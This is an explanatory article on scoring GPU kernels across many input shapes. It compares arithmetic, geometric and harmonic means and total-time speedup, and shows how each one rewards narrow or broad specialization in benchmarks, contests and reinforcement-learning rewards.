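# Scoring one GPU kernel over many input shapes: how the aggregation rule rewards or discourages narrow specialization

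## What has to be decided before many shapes become one score?

A GPU kernel is a program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU) and carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, using thousands of threads at once. Programmers and now language models write kernels, but most people who train or run neural networks never do. They call a library such as PyTorch, which picks and launches a kernel for them. Many of these stock kernels are far from optimal, according to GPU MODE's *Getting Started*, the guide to a site where programmers compete to write faster ones.

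One kernel usually has to serve inputs of many sizes. The shape of a call is the set of sizes of its input tensors (arrays of numbers). For a matrix multiplication, the shape is M, N and K, where an M × K matrix times a K × N matrix gives an M × N result. To judge a kernel, a benchmark's designers time it on several shapes and apply an aggregation rule, which is the full procedure that turns the runtimes and correctness results into one score. The choice of rule matters because the fastest code for one shape is often not the fastest for another, so two reasonable rules can rank the same two kernels differently.

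### Why the best code depends on the shape

When a neural network layer has an M by K weight matrix, N is the batch size, the number of inputs that go through the layer together. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* works out this multiplication with M = K = 8192 for N = 128 and N = 8192. The GPU has to do 2 × M × N × K arithmetic operations, read both input matrices from memory and write the result back. With 16-bit numbers, it does MNK / (MK + NK + MN) operations per byte moved, which is 124.1 for N = 128 and 2730 for N = 8192.

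An NVIDIA V100 can do 138.9 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. At batch size 128, the job is memory-bound because data arrives too slowly to keep the arithmetic units busy. At batch size 8192, data arrives faster than the chip can process it, so the job is compute-bound. This rule of thumb leaves out on-chip caches, but it implies that a programmer would try to move fewer bytes in the first case and keep the arithmetic units full in the second.

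Batch size also affects the choice of tile size. A GPU kernel divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and distributes them across the chip's multiprocessors, of which an NVIDIA A100 has 108. Larger tiles reuse data better. With tiles of 256 by 128, the large batch gives 2048 tiles, which is almost exactly 19 full rounds of 108. The small batch gives only 32 tiles, leaving 76 multiprocessors idle. Tiles of 64 by 64 would give the small batch 256 tiles, enough to occupy every multiprocessor, but the work on each tile would be less efficient.

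Leftover elements at the edges of the output also waste work. A 256 by 256 output fits exactly into four 128 by 128 tiles. Adding one row requires six tiles, two of them nearly empty, so the GPU does 1.5 times the arithmetic for 0.39% more useful work. A round with only a few tiles is similarly wasteful. In another of NVIDIA's examples, increasing N from 1536 to 1544 raises the tile count from 108 to 117 and roughly doubles the runtime, because a second round of nine tiles takes nearly as long as a full one.

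Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, measured how much slower a kernel runs when its settings don't suit the input size. They kept the algorithm fixed and varied the tile sizes and thread counts by hand. A tile setting of 32 in every dimension was within 3% of the best for a 32 × 32 × 32 matrix multiplication, but at 4096 × 4096 × 4096 it took 26.9 milliseconds, compared with 16.1 for the best setting. For softmax, an operation that turns a row of numbers into probabilities, 256 threads per block was the best choice at one size but 1.76 times slower than the best at a larger one.

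Redko and colleagues tested the settings that language models kept choosing. When they asked models for kernels at ten sizes, from small to large, three parameter values covered up to 78% of the matrix multiplication kernels, and explicitly telling the model to attend to the size made no measurable difference. So these models do not specialize much unprompted. If a trained model does, the score it was trained on may be the reason.

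### Narrow kernels, broad kernels and guarded fast paths

A candidate kernel is nearly always scored against a baseline, which is the existing implementation, often PyTorch's own. The speedup on a shape is the baseline's runtime divided by the candidate's. A speedup of 2 means the candidate takes half as long as the baseline, and anything below 1 means it is slower.

A narrow kernel is much faster than the baseline on a few shapes, but on the others it only matches the baseline, runs slower or gives wrong results. A broad kernel has a similar, moderate speedup on every shape. If a narrow kernel has speedups of 4, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 on four shapes and a broad one has 1.5 on all four, the arithmetic mean ranks the narrow kernel higher, 1.6 to 1.5, even though it is slower than the baseline on three of the four shapes.

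Specialization is normal engineering. For example, NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, picks among several tilings according to the dimensions of each call. The usual way to specialize safely is a guarded fast path, in which specialized code runs only when the input meets a tested condition, and a general, correct version handles all other inputs.

Brian (2026), in *GPUMODE Matmul v2*, describes building an entry for a GPU MODE contest with eight matrix shapes. With PyTorch's routine, the whole run took about 3 milliseconds, including about 2.2 for the largest shape. Brian wrote custom code for three large shapes but dropped the code for one because it gave wrong answers. The final entry uses custom code for the two remaining shapes and PyTorch for everything else. It cut the largest shape's time from about 2219 to 2062 microseconds and came first on its GPU model.

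The gains in that entry are narrow, but they seem unobjectionable because a user with any other shape still gets PyTorch's speed and PyTorch's answer. Specialization becomes a problem when the fast path has no guard, when the general version behind it is slow, or when the author tunes two shapes the user rarely calls and neglects the ones the user calls most often. The question for each aggregation rule is when it rewards this unwanted kind of specialization.

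### From score to training reward

A contest entrant reads the scoring rules and decides where to put effort. Training steers a language model toward higher scores more crudely. The model writes several kernels for each task, a harness tests and times each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring kernels more likely.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write kernels this way. In the simpler of their two set-ups, the model writes 16 kernels per task. A wrong kernel scores 0, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In an invented group of four, with one wrong kernel and three correct ones with speedups of 0.5, 1 and 2, the scores are 0, 0.8, 1.3 and 2.3. The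 average is 1.1, and the normalized scores are about −1.3, −0.4, +0.2 and +1.4. Training makes the last two kernels more likely and the first two less likely, even though the second is correct. *MusaCoder* (2026), a project for GPUs from the Chinese maker Moore Threads, normalizes scores within a group in the same way in its first stage of reinforcement learning.

How strongly a kernel is reinforced depends on how its score compares with the others in its group. If the narrow and broad kernels from the example above are in the same group, the aggregation rule determines which is reinforced more. The rule can therefore favor narrow kernels even if nobody intends it to and the model never sees the rule.

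The same score often has other uses. GPU MODE ranks contest entries by it, with a separate ranking for each type of GPU. People can also use a score to choose which implementation to run. NVIDIA mentions frameworks with a "benchmark" mode that times every available implementation before a training run and keeps the fastest. A combined score is necessary when a kernel has to be judged on all the shapes together, but not when the choice is made separately for each shape.

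### KernelBench, where each task has one shape

*KernelBench*, the best-known benchmark for kernels written by language models, avoids the problem by using only one input shape per task. It has 250 tasks, each a piece of PyTorch code to replace with something faster. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) note that the best kernel depends on the size and data type of the tensors, so each task includes a function that fixes both. The harness checks a kernel on five sets of random values of the same shape and times it on that shape, so each task yields one speedup and needs no aggregation.

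Aggregation comes in only across tasks, through a metric called fast_p:

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel whose speedup exceeds p) / (all tasks)

With p = 0, this is the share of kernels that are correct, and with p = 1, the share that are both correct and faster than PyTorch. It only counts the kernels that pass the threshold, so at p = 1 a speedup of 1.01 counts as much as a speedup of 12. Several models exceeded a speedup of 12 on a task with a diagonal matrix.

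The single shape was deliberate. In their blog post on the benchmark, Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, the designers call specialization against generality a common trade-off, and explain that they wanted a cheap and quick way to get specialized kernels. They therefore limited the correctness checks to the specified shapes. That is a sensible position, but it has a consequence for training. Baronio and colleagues trained on 180 KernelBench tasks, and in such a reward a kernel that works only at the listed size earns exactly what an equally fast kernel that works at every size would earn. (How such kernels do on shapes outside the benchmark is a matter for measurement.)

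Scoring a kernel on one configuration also makes the result depend heavily on how well that configuration was chosen. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that the benchmark's designers later lengthened the workloads because limits such as memory bandwidth show up only in sustained runs. It also notes that METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had filtered out 43 tasks when it re-ran the benchmark, some because their outputs were so small that they fell within the error tolerance.

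### The choices inside an aggregation rule

Anyone who times more than one shape has to settle six things, roughly in this order.

1. Which shapes to use. The sample task in GPU MODE's *Creating a Python Leaderboard* lists test sizes of 128, 129 and 256 and benchmark sizes from 1024 to 65,536. The odd 129 is a good way to catch code that mishandles leftovers. *FastKernels* (2026), a benchmark built from recorded runs of real models, starts from 12.4 million calls and ends with 582 timed cases, at most five per operator: the smallest, the median and the largest problem, then the most frequent ones. A shape that nobody picks has no influence on the score, however often people use it.

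2. What to record for each shape. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes speedup over a reference as the usual measure of performance and lists efficient use of the hardware as another. Raw runtime is a third option. For efficiency one can divide the roofline time, a lower bound computed from the shape's arithmetic and memory traffic and the chip's peak rates, by the measured time. The choice can reverse a verdict. In one of Brian's early sweeps the custom code had a speedup of 1.14 on the smaller of the two shapes and 1.06 on the larger, yet it saved 45 microseconds on the smaller and 132 on the larger.

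3. What to do with wrong results. One wrong shape can sink the whole kernel, as in Brian's contest. It can also count as zero for that shape alone, or drop out of the average, which is a much gentler treatment than it sounds.

4. How much each shape counts. Equal weights are the default, and production use is the obvious alternative. Adding up raw runtimes also sets weights, whether or not anybody meant it to: in Brian's first version the largest of eight shapes made up about 74% of the total.

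5. Which mean to take. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means differ in how far one very large speedup can make up for several poor ones. sankalp, in *Auto-research with codex*, describes another GPU MODE contest, on a matrix factorization, that ranked correct entries by the geometric mean of their runtimes.

6. Whether to add penalties or caps. A rule can deduct for the worst shape or for any regression (a shape on which the candidate is slower than the baseline), and it can stop paying beyond some speedup.

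A recent training reward involves nearly all of these decisions. In *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to write kernels for Huawei's Ascend processors. Their harness times each shape separately and takes the geometric mean of the speedups over the shapes with valid measurements. A kernel that compiles and passes nine of ten correctness cases gets 0.71 points and nothing for speed. One that passes all ten gets 0.90 plus a speed bonus that grows with the geometric mean and reaches its maximum of 0.40 when the mean is 2.

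The order of capping and averaging affects the score, even when every other choice is fixed. Zhou and colleagues apply the cap to the combined speedup. A kernel that is ten times faster than the baseline on one shape and level with it on three others has a geometric mean speedup of 1.78, which is under the cap, so the tenfold speedup counts in full. If they had capped each shape's speedup at 2 before averaging, the same kernel would have scored 1.19.

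## What does each kind of mean measure?

Zhou and colleagues average speedups with a geometric mean, and the contest that sankalp describes does the same with runtimes. Computer architects have argued since at least 1986 about whether anyone should use the geometric mean this way. Most of the disagreement is about what each mean measures, which is easiest to see from the formulas.

Let b_i be the baseline's runtime on shape i and c_i the candidate's, so that the speedup on that shape is s_i = b_i / c_i. For n shapes, the unweighted means are:

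arithmetic mean = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n) / n

geometric mean = (s_1 × s_2 × … × s_n)^(1/n)

harmonic mean = n / (1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + … + 1/s_n)

To make some shapes count more than others, give each a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1:

weighted arithmetic mean = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + … + w_n s_n

weighted geometric mean = s_1^w_1 × s_2^w_2 × … × s_n^w_n

weighted harmonic mean = 1 / (w_1/s_1 + w_2/s_2 + … + w_n/s_n)

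Total-time speedup starts from the runtimes instead. It needs a stated mix of calls, with k_i calls of shape i:

total-time speedup = (k_1 b_1 + … + k_n b_n) / (k_1 c_1 + … + k_n c_n)

If a kernel has a speedup of 4 on one shape and 1 on another, the arithmetic mean of its speedups is 2.5, the geometric mean is 2 and the harmonic mean is 1.6. These unweighted means always come in this order, and they are equal only when all the speedups are equal. Total-time speedup can fall anywhere between the smallest and largest speedups, depending on how the baseline time is split between the shapes. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds on the shape with the fourfold speedup and 900 on the other, one call of each gives a total-time speedup of 1000 / 925, or 1.08. If the baseline times are swapped, the total-time speedup is 1000 / 325, or 3.08.

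The gap between the means depends on how uneven the speedups are. If v is the variance of their natural logarithms, the arithmetic mean is roughly e^(v/2) times the geometric mean, which is larger than the harmonic mean by about the same factor. This approximation is good only when the spread is moderate. So the choice of mean can greatly change the score of a narrow kernel but has little effect on that of a broad one.

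The result also depends on which quantity is averaged. The arithmetic mean of runtimes is the total time divided by the number of shapes, and it is largely unrelated to the arithmetic mean of speedups. Some benchmarks report normalized runtimes, c_i / b_i, where lower is better. The arithmetic mean of those is 1 divided by the harmonic mean of the speedups. Two benchmarks that both report an "arithmetic mean" can therefore be using opposite rules, if one averages speedups and the other averages normalized runtimes.

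### Total time is a weighted harmonic mean

Total-time speedup and the harmonic mean are closely related. Let B be the baseline's total time for the mix. A shape's time share is w_i = k_i b_i / B, the fraction of baseline runtime it accounts for. The candidate spends k_i c_i on that shape, and since c_i = b_i / s_i, this equals B w_i / s_i. Adding up over the shapes gives the candidate's total time:

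candidate time = B × (w_1/s_1 + w_2/s_2 + … + w_n/s_n)

Dividing B by this total cancels B:

total-time speedup = 1 / (w_1/s_1 + w_2/s_2 + … + w_n/s_n)

This is the harmonic mean of the speedups weighted by time share. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that speed up whole programs, uses the same identity to explain its scores. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) derives it as a generalization of Amdahl's law, the standard formula for a program's overall speedup when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction p of the runtime gets s times faster and the rest stays the same, the identity reduces to Amdahl's 1 / (1 − p + p/s).

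John shows in *More on finding a Single Number to indicate Overall Performance* that the same number is also a weighted arithmetic mean, with weights that are shares of the candidate's time instead of the baseline's. If C is the candidate's total time, shape i gets the weight k_i c_i / C. Multiplying by s_i = b_i / c_i gives k_i b_i / C, and the sum over all shapes is B / C.

By the two identities, the unweighted harmonic mean equals total-time speedup when every shape takes the same time in the baseline, and the unweighted arithmetic mean equals it when every shape takes the same time in the candidate. John illustrates this with five programs whose speedups stay fixed at 2, 1, 4, 0.8 and 1.25 while their running times vary. When the baseline times are 500, 50, 200, 1000 and 250 seconds, the overall speedup is 1.11, because the program that slowed down accounts for half the baseline time.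 The overall speedup is 1.32, the harmonic mean, if all five programs take equal time on the baseline, and 1.81, the arithmetic mean, if they take equal time on the improved system.

The arithmetic mean's assumption is odd for ranking kernels, because it makes the mix of calls depend on the kernel. Suppose the baseline takes 100 microseconds on each of two shapes, and a candidate with speedups of 4 and 1 takes 25 and 100 microseconds. The candidate spends equal time on both shapes only if the mix has four calls of the first shape for each call of the second. On that mix the baseline takes 500 microseconds and the candidate takes 200, which gives the arithmetic mean of 2.5. A rival with speedups of 1 and 4 gets its 2.5 on the opposite mix. The arithmetic mean in effect scores each kernel on a workload that calls its best shape most often. The harmonic mean scores both kernels on the same mix,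 one call of each shape, and gives both 200 / 125, or 1.6.

The arithmetic mean of speeds is correct when each workload runs for a fixed amount of time. John describes a computer that spends half of every day on logic simulation and the other half on chemistry codes, so a faster machine does more work in the same hours. GPU kernels seldom run this way. A neural network calls its kernels a set number of times for a given input, so a faster kernel makes the job end sooner.

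### What happens when the baseline changes

Another weakness of the arithmetic mean of speedups is that it can make each of two kernels look faster than the other, depending on which is the baseline. Suppose kernel A takes 10 microseconds on one shape and 100 on another, while kernel B takes 100 and 10. With B as the baseline, A has speedups of 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05. With A as the baseline, B has speedups of 0.1 and 10, which also average 5.05.

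The unweighted harmonic mean has the same fault in reverse. It gives 0.198 whichever kernel is the baseline, so each kernel appears to be about five times slower than the other. The geometric mean gives 1 in both cases. Total-time speedup with one call of each shape also gives 1, since both kernels take 110 microseconds in total.

Baseline times can change even when every candidate is compared with the same PyTorch routine, because PyTorch changes between versions and runs differently on different chips. The table shows how A and B score against a baseline that takes 200 and 100 microseconds on the two shapes, and against one that takes 100 and 200.

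| Combined speedup | A, baseline 200 and 100 | B, baseline 200 and 100 | A, baseline 100 and 200 | B, baseline 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| Geometric mean | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.47 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.90 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 1.90 |
| Total time, one call of each | 2.73 | 2.73 | 2.73 | 2.73 |

Changing the baseline changes the winner under the arithmetic mean, even though both candidates stay the same. It also changes the winner under the harmonic mean, and the two means give different winners with either baseline.

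The geometric mean avoids this because the geometric mean of a set of ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means:

geometric mean of speedups = (geometric mean of baseline runtimes) / (geometric mean of candidate runtimes)

Geometric-mean speedup is the baseline's geometric-mean runtime divided by the candidate's. The numerator is the same for every candidate, so ranking kernels by highest geometric-mean speedup gives the same order as ranking them by lowest geometric-mean runtime. Total-time speedup also has a fixed numerator, so for a given mix of calls, its ranking is independent of the baseline too, although people often present this independence as a special virtue of the geometric mean.

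This also applies to training. If every kernel in a GRPO group is correct and the speed score is a geometric-mean or total-time speedup, changing the baseline multiplies all the speed scores by the same constant. Normalization within the group then removes that constant. With an arithmetic or unweighted harmonic mean of speedups, changing the baseline can change which kernels training reinforces.

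### How GPU MODE ranks entries

GPU MODE uses the version without a baseline. It ranks entries by the geometric mean of the benchmark results in two contests for AMD's MI300 chip, one on 8-bit matrix multiplication and the other on the decoding step of multi-head latent attention, an operation in DeepSeek's language models.

The matrix multiplication contest has six shapes, and its organizers published a roofline ("speed of light") time for each. The times range from 3.17 to 155.30 microseconds, and the largest shape accounts for 59% of their sum. If a kernel running at these speeds took 10% less time on one shape, its geometric mean would fall by 1.7%, whichever shape it was. Its total time would fall by 5.9% if the shape was the largest and by 0.12% if it was the smallest. The geometric mean therefore gives entrants as much reason to work on the 3-microsecond shape as on the 155-microsecond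 one.

Both contests also promise a grand prize to the solution closest to the speed of light, but the rules don't specify how to combine closeness over the shapes. If the organizers took the geometric mean of roofline time divided by measured time, the order of entries within one contest would be the same as before, because the roofline times would cancel out like any other baseline. Such a score could only be useful for comparing entries from different contests.

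### One contest entry scored four ways

Another GPU MODE contest, for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, was on grouped matrix multiplication, which is used in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token (a piece of text) to a few of many small subnetworks called experts, and each expert multiplies its batch of tokens by its own weights. The batches differ in size, so M varies between experts while N and K stay the same. A grouped kernel does all the multiplications in a single launch.

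The contest timed kernels on four such groups. Groups A and B have eight multiplications each, and groups C and D have two each. The table below gives the times for the organizers' reference kernel and for the first and final versions of an entry that came sixth on NVIDIA's leaderboard. The summary rows are calculated from these times.

| | Reference (µs) | First version (µs) | Speedup | Final version (µs) | Speedup |
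|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape A | 351 | 641 | 0.55 | 47.5 | 7.39 |
| Shape B | 341 | 451 | 0.76 | 45.0 | 7.58 |
| Shape C | 167 | 142 | 1.18 | 14.3 | 11.68 |
| Shape D | 146 | 80.2 | 1.82 | 10.5 | 13.90 |
| Arithmetic mean of speedups | | | 1.08 | | 10.1 |
| Geometric mean | 232 | 240 | 0.97 | 23.8 | 9.8 |
| Harmonic mean of speedups | | | 0.88 | | 9.4 |
| Total time, one call of each | 1005 | 1314 | 0.76 | 117.3 | 8.6 |

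The entrant gave the reference's geometric mean as 238 microseconds, but the geometric mean of the four listed times is 232. Rounding to the nearest microsecond can't explain the difference. Using 238 would make the final version's geometric-mean speedup 10.0 instead of 9.8.

For the final version, the variance of the logarithms is 0.075, so the rule for the gap between means predicts about 3.8% between neighboring means. The actual gaps are 3.8% and 3.7%. Total-time speedup is lower still because shapes A and B take up 69% of the reference's time and have the smallest speedups. The difference between a score of 8.6 and one of 10.1 would not change anyone's judgment of this kernel.

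Whether the first version improves on the reference depends on the averaging method. It is 8% faster by the arithmetic mean, slightly slower by the geometric mean, and 31% longer in total time. That version launched each multiplication separately, so it incurred the launch overhead eight times on A and B but only twice on C and D.

The winning entry had a geometric mean of 16.0 microseconds, about two thirds of the sixth-placed entry's 23.8. That ratio would be the same if both entries' times were divided by those of any reference kernel. But you can't tell from these two averages alone which kernel would finish a given set of calls sooner.

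### The case for total time

Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, recommended the geometric mean for results normalized to a reference machine because, as derived above, the machines' relative standing then doesn't depend on which of them is the reference.

Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that this makes the geometric mean consistent but "consistently wrong". He takes the time a computer needs for a specified amount of work as the ultimate measure of its performance, so a good score should be proportional to total time, or inversely proportional if the score is a speed. In his example, three computers each run two programs of 100 million arithmetic operations each. Computer 1 takes 1 and 1000 seconds, computer 2 takes 10 and 100, and computer 3 takes 20 and 20.

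| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time (seconds) | 1001 | 110 | 40 |
| Arithmetic mean speed (million operations per second) | 50.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean speed | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harmonic mean speed | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

The arithmetic mean rates computer 1 the fastest by a factor of nearly ten, although it takes 25 times as long as computer 3 to run both programs. The geometric mean rates computers 1 and 2 equal, although one takes nine times as long as the other. Only the harmonic mean agrees with the total times, because when every program does the same amount of work, the harmonic mean of the speeds is the total number of operations divided by the total time. The same holds for kernels if a benchmark records operations per second on each shape and weights each shape by its number of operations.

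Smith also reworked an example from Fleming and Wallace, in which three processors run two programs with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Processor X needs 20 and 40 units of time, Y needs 10 and 80, and Z needs 40 and 20. By weighted total time, Y is the slowest, at 38 units to X's 28 and Z's 32. By weighted geometric mean, Y is the fastest, at 23.0 to X's 26.4 and Z's 30.3. To fix the baseline problem, Smith proposed adding up the times first and then dividing by the reference machine's total.

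A deeper objection to the geometric mean is that it doesn't correspond to any fixed workload. *Choosing the Right Mean*, a supplement to Patterson and Hennessy's textbook on computer design, considers two computers with the same times as Smith's first two. The geometric mean is equal for both, but their total times are equal only for a user who runs the first program 100 times as often as the second. An exercise in the supplement adds the third computer. The geometric mean agrees with total time for computers 1 and 3 if the first program runs 31.6 times as often as the second, and for computers 2 and 3 if it runs 3.16 times as often. So each comparison in the ranking assumes a different pattern of use. The supplement recommends measuring a real workload and weighting the programs by how often they run. If that is impossible, it suggests scaling the programs to take equal time on some chosen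 computer, which makes the assumed mix explicit. Ranking by total time is then the same as ranking by the unweighted harmonic mean of speedups over that computer.

John rejects the geometric mean on similar grounds. It makes sense when the parts multiply to form the whole, as the gains of an amplifier's stages do, but runtimes add. Touati (2009), in *Towards a Statistical Methodology to Evaluate Program Speedups and their Optimisation Techniques*, goes further, arguing that no plain mean can fairly summarize the speedups of different programs, since the programs differ in importance. A 5% speedup on a program that runs for three days saves more than three hours, while tripling the speed of a three-second program saves two seconds.

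### The case for the geometric mean

Grassl (1992), an employee of the supercomputer maker Cray Research, pointed out in the Usenet post *Re: Geometric Mean or Median* that the two sides start from different assumptions. Fleming and Wallace assume results normalized to a particular machine, while Smith assumes that work consists of equally important arithmetic operations. Some benchmarks fit one of these assumptions, and some fit neither.

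Nematallah has since turned this observation into a procedure, which begins by separating two uses of a mean. When a benchmark times the same kernel on the same shape many times, a mean estimates the typical runtime, and the right choice of mean depends on how the measurements are distributed. When a benchmark combines different shapes to decide which kernel is better, the mean is a score, and the distribution is irrelevant. The geometric mean therefore can't be justified as a score by one traditional argument, that ratios of runtimes tend to follow a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithms form a bell curve).

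Nematallah chooses the mean for a score by asking whether relative or absolute changes matter. If a 10% improvement should count the same on every program, the geometric mean is correct, because multiplying any one value by a given factor has the same effect on the result. If a saved second should count the same wherever it occurs, the score should follow total time, which means using the arithmetic mean of runtimes or the harmonic mean of speedups, weighted by time share.

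On this view, relative changes matter when a program's running time is unrelated to its importance. Nematallah's main example is SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of benchmark programs for processors. On one server, one program in the set takes 503 seconds and another takes 113, but nobody thinks the first is 4.5 times as important. The running times depend on how the benchmark's designers set up the programs, so adding them up would weight the programs by an arbitrary choice.

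In *R.I.P. Geomean Speedup*, Eeckhout (2024) proposed replacing the geometric mean with a harmonic mean based on either equal work or equal time. Nematallah objects that the proposal assumes the programs run back to back and that the user cares about the total time. A benchmark suite is a collection of independent tasks, and few people run them in sequence except to benchmark a machine.

This is a fair objection for SPEC, but it has less force for kernels in use. When a neural network runs, most of its kernels do execute one after another, and the user waits for the total. If the benchmark's shapes and call counts come from a real model, absolute savings are what matter, and Nematallah's own test leads to total-time speedup. Many lists of shapes have no such counts, though. The six shapes in GPU MODE's contest come from DeepSeek-R1, a large language model, but the list doesn't include how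 often the model uses each one. A plain sum would then give the largest shape 59% of the weight simply because it is large. The geometric mean avoids that by treating equal percentage gains as equally valuable, which is also an assumption about what users want. I would not call it neutral. <br>

### Whether the choice matters in practice

Citron, Hurani and Gnadrey (2006), in *The Harmonic or Geometric Mean: Does It Really Matter?*, held, according to Nematallah, that the choice of mean makes little difference. Nematallah tested this on SPEC throughput scores for more than 9000 machines. The arithmetic and harmonic means were strongly correlated over the whole set, but they could still rank two machines differently. One Supermicro server had a slightly higher arithmetic mean than an NEC server, while the NEC's harmonic mean was 19% higher.

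In *Accelerate Bench*, which covers program optimization by AI agents, 342 correct submissions with complete timings had a total-time speedup above 1. Only 5 of them fell below 1 under a harmonic mean that weights every case equally. Of the 175 with a total-time speedup of at least 1.25, only 4 fell below 1.25 under the equal-weight mean. The choice of score clearly mattered little there, but this is a mild test. Both scores are harmonic means that differ only in their weights, and the comparison checked whether a submission cleared a threshold, not how it ranked against others. Nothing in these counts indicates that the agents were trained to exploit either score.

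Some researchers choose a mean by asking whether one side of the comparison is a fixed baseline. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compares the speed of different code patches that fix the same software problem. It uses the geometric mean because the human-written patch is only one solution among several and may not be the fastest, so swapping the two sides shouldn't affect the conclusion. It contrasts this with related studies that measure speedup against a fixed expert solution and usually take the harmonic mean. Kernel benchmarks mostly resemble those studies, since the user already has PyTorch's routine and wants to know what switching would gain. The time saved on the calls they actually make matters more to that user than the symmetry of the geometric mean.

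## Under which mean does a narrowly specialized kernel win?

Training reinforces kernels that score well, so it matters where a little extra speed raises the score most. For the three means there is one formula for this, because all of them are power means. The power mean of order p is:

M_p = (w_1 s_1^p + w_2 s_2^p + … + w_n s_n^p)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the weighted arithmetic mean and p = −1 the weighted harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean. Taking the logarithm of M_p and differentiating with respect to the logarithm of s_i gives shape i's share of the score:

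share_i = w_i s_i^p / (w_1 s_1^p + w_2 s_2^p + … + w_n s_n^p)

If the speedup on shape i rises by 1%, the score rises by about share_i percent, so a shape with a share of 0.3 adds about 0.3%. The shares always add up to 1.

Under the arithmetic mean, a shape's share of the score is proportional to its weight times its speedup. With equal weights, the shape with the largest speedup is the best one to keep working on, because a given percentage improvement there raises the score most, and each further gain increases its share.

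Under the geometric mean, s_i^0 is 1, so the share equals the weight. A 1% gain raises the score by the same amount on a shape with a speedup of 12 as on one with a speedup of 0.8.

Under the harmonic mean, a shape's share is proportional to its weight divided by its speedup, so the shape with the lowest speedup matters most. That shape may not have the longest runtime, since a tiny matrix multiplication can have the worst speedup in the set. But if the weights are time shares, share_i is the fraction of the candidate's own runtime spent on shape i, and the formula matches the usual advice to programmers to work on whatever currently takes the most time.

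### Ten shapes, one of them very fast

Suppose a benchmark has ten equally weighted shapes, and the baseline takes 100 microseconds on each. A broad kernel has a speedup of 1.5 on all ten. A narrow kernel has a speedup of 12 on one shape and 0.8 on the other nine. A third kernel uses a guard to run specialized code only on that one shape, where its speedup is also 12, and calls the baseline's code on the other nine, where its speedup is 1.0. Weighting the shapes by production use would change the numbers that follow.

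| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Time for one call of each shape (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: 1.5 on all ten | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 667 |
| Narrow: 12 on one, 0.8 on nine | 1.92 | 1.05 | 0.88 | 1133 |
| Guarded: 12 on one, 1.0 on nine | 2.10 | 1.28 | 1.10 | 908 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the narrow kernel well above the broad one, although the narrow kernel takes 70% longer to finish the ten calls. The broad kernel wins easily under the geometric and harmonic means. The geometric mean still puts the narrow kernel slightly ahead of the baseline, which would finish the calls in 1000 microseconds. Only the harmonic mean correctly scores the narrow kernel as slower than the baseline.

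Adding the guard raises a narrow kernel's score under every mean, by 25% under the harmonic mean, 22% under the geometric mean and only 9% under the arithmetic mean. Leaving it out is therefore never the best choice, but the arithmetic mean gives a model the least reason to fix the nine slow shapes.

The shares show where a model would gain by working next on the narrow kernel:

| Share of the score | The 12x shape | Each of the nine 0.8x shapes |
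|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 62.5% | 4.2% |
| Geometric mean | 10% | 10% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.7% | 11.0% |

A 1% gain on the fast shape raises the arithmetic mean 15 times as much as the same gain on a slow shape, but it raises the harmonic mean only a fifteenth as much.

The contrast is larger when measured in time saved. The narrow kernel takes 8.3 microseconds on its fast shape and 125 on each of the others. Saving one microsecond on the fast shape raises its speedup from 12 to 13.6 and adds 0.16 to the arithmetic mean. Saving one microsecond on a slow shape adds only 0.0006, about 250 times less, even though the user saves the same amount of time. The geometric mean also rises more for the microsecond saved on the fast shape, by a factor of about 16. The harmonic mean rises equally for both savings here because the baseline times are all the same.

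### How far one shape can carry the score

A twelvefold speedup is arbitrary, so we should work out how much speedup the guarded kernel would need on its one shape to beat the broad kernel.

With the arithmetic mean, the one speedup plus nine has to exceed 15, so the speedup must be above 6. With the geometric mean, the tenth root of the speedup has to exceed 1.5, so the speedup must be above 1.5^10, or about 58. With the harmonic mean, no speedup is enough. Even if the fast shape took no time, the other nine would still take 900 of the original 1000 microseconds, so the score can't exceed 10/9, or about 1.11. In general, speeding up a shape with weight w can raise the harmonic mean of an otherwise unchanged kernel to at most 1 / (1 − w).

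The thresholds are higher without the guard. If the other nine shapes run at 0.8, the fast shape needs a speedup above 7.8 under the arithmetic mean and about 430 under the geometric mean. The harmonic mean can't exceed 0.89, so under that rule the kernel can't even match the baseline.

These limits loosen quickly as the fast path covers more shapes. The next table gives the speedup a guarded kernel must exceed on every shape its fast path covers to outscore a kernel with a speedup of 1.5 on all shapes.

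| Shapes covered by the fast path | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 6 | 58 | impossible |
| 2 of 10 | 3.5 | 7.6 | impossible |
| 3 of 10 | 2.7 | 3.9 | impossible |
| 4 of 10 | 2.25 | 2.8 | 6 |
| 5 of 10 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 |

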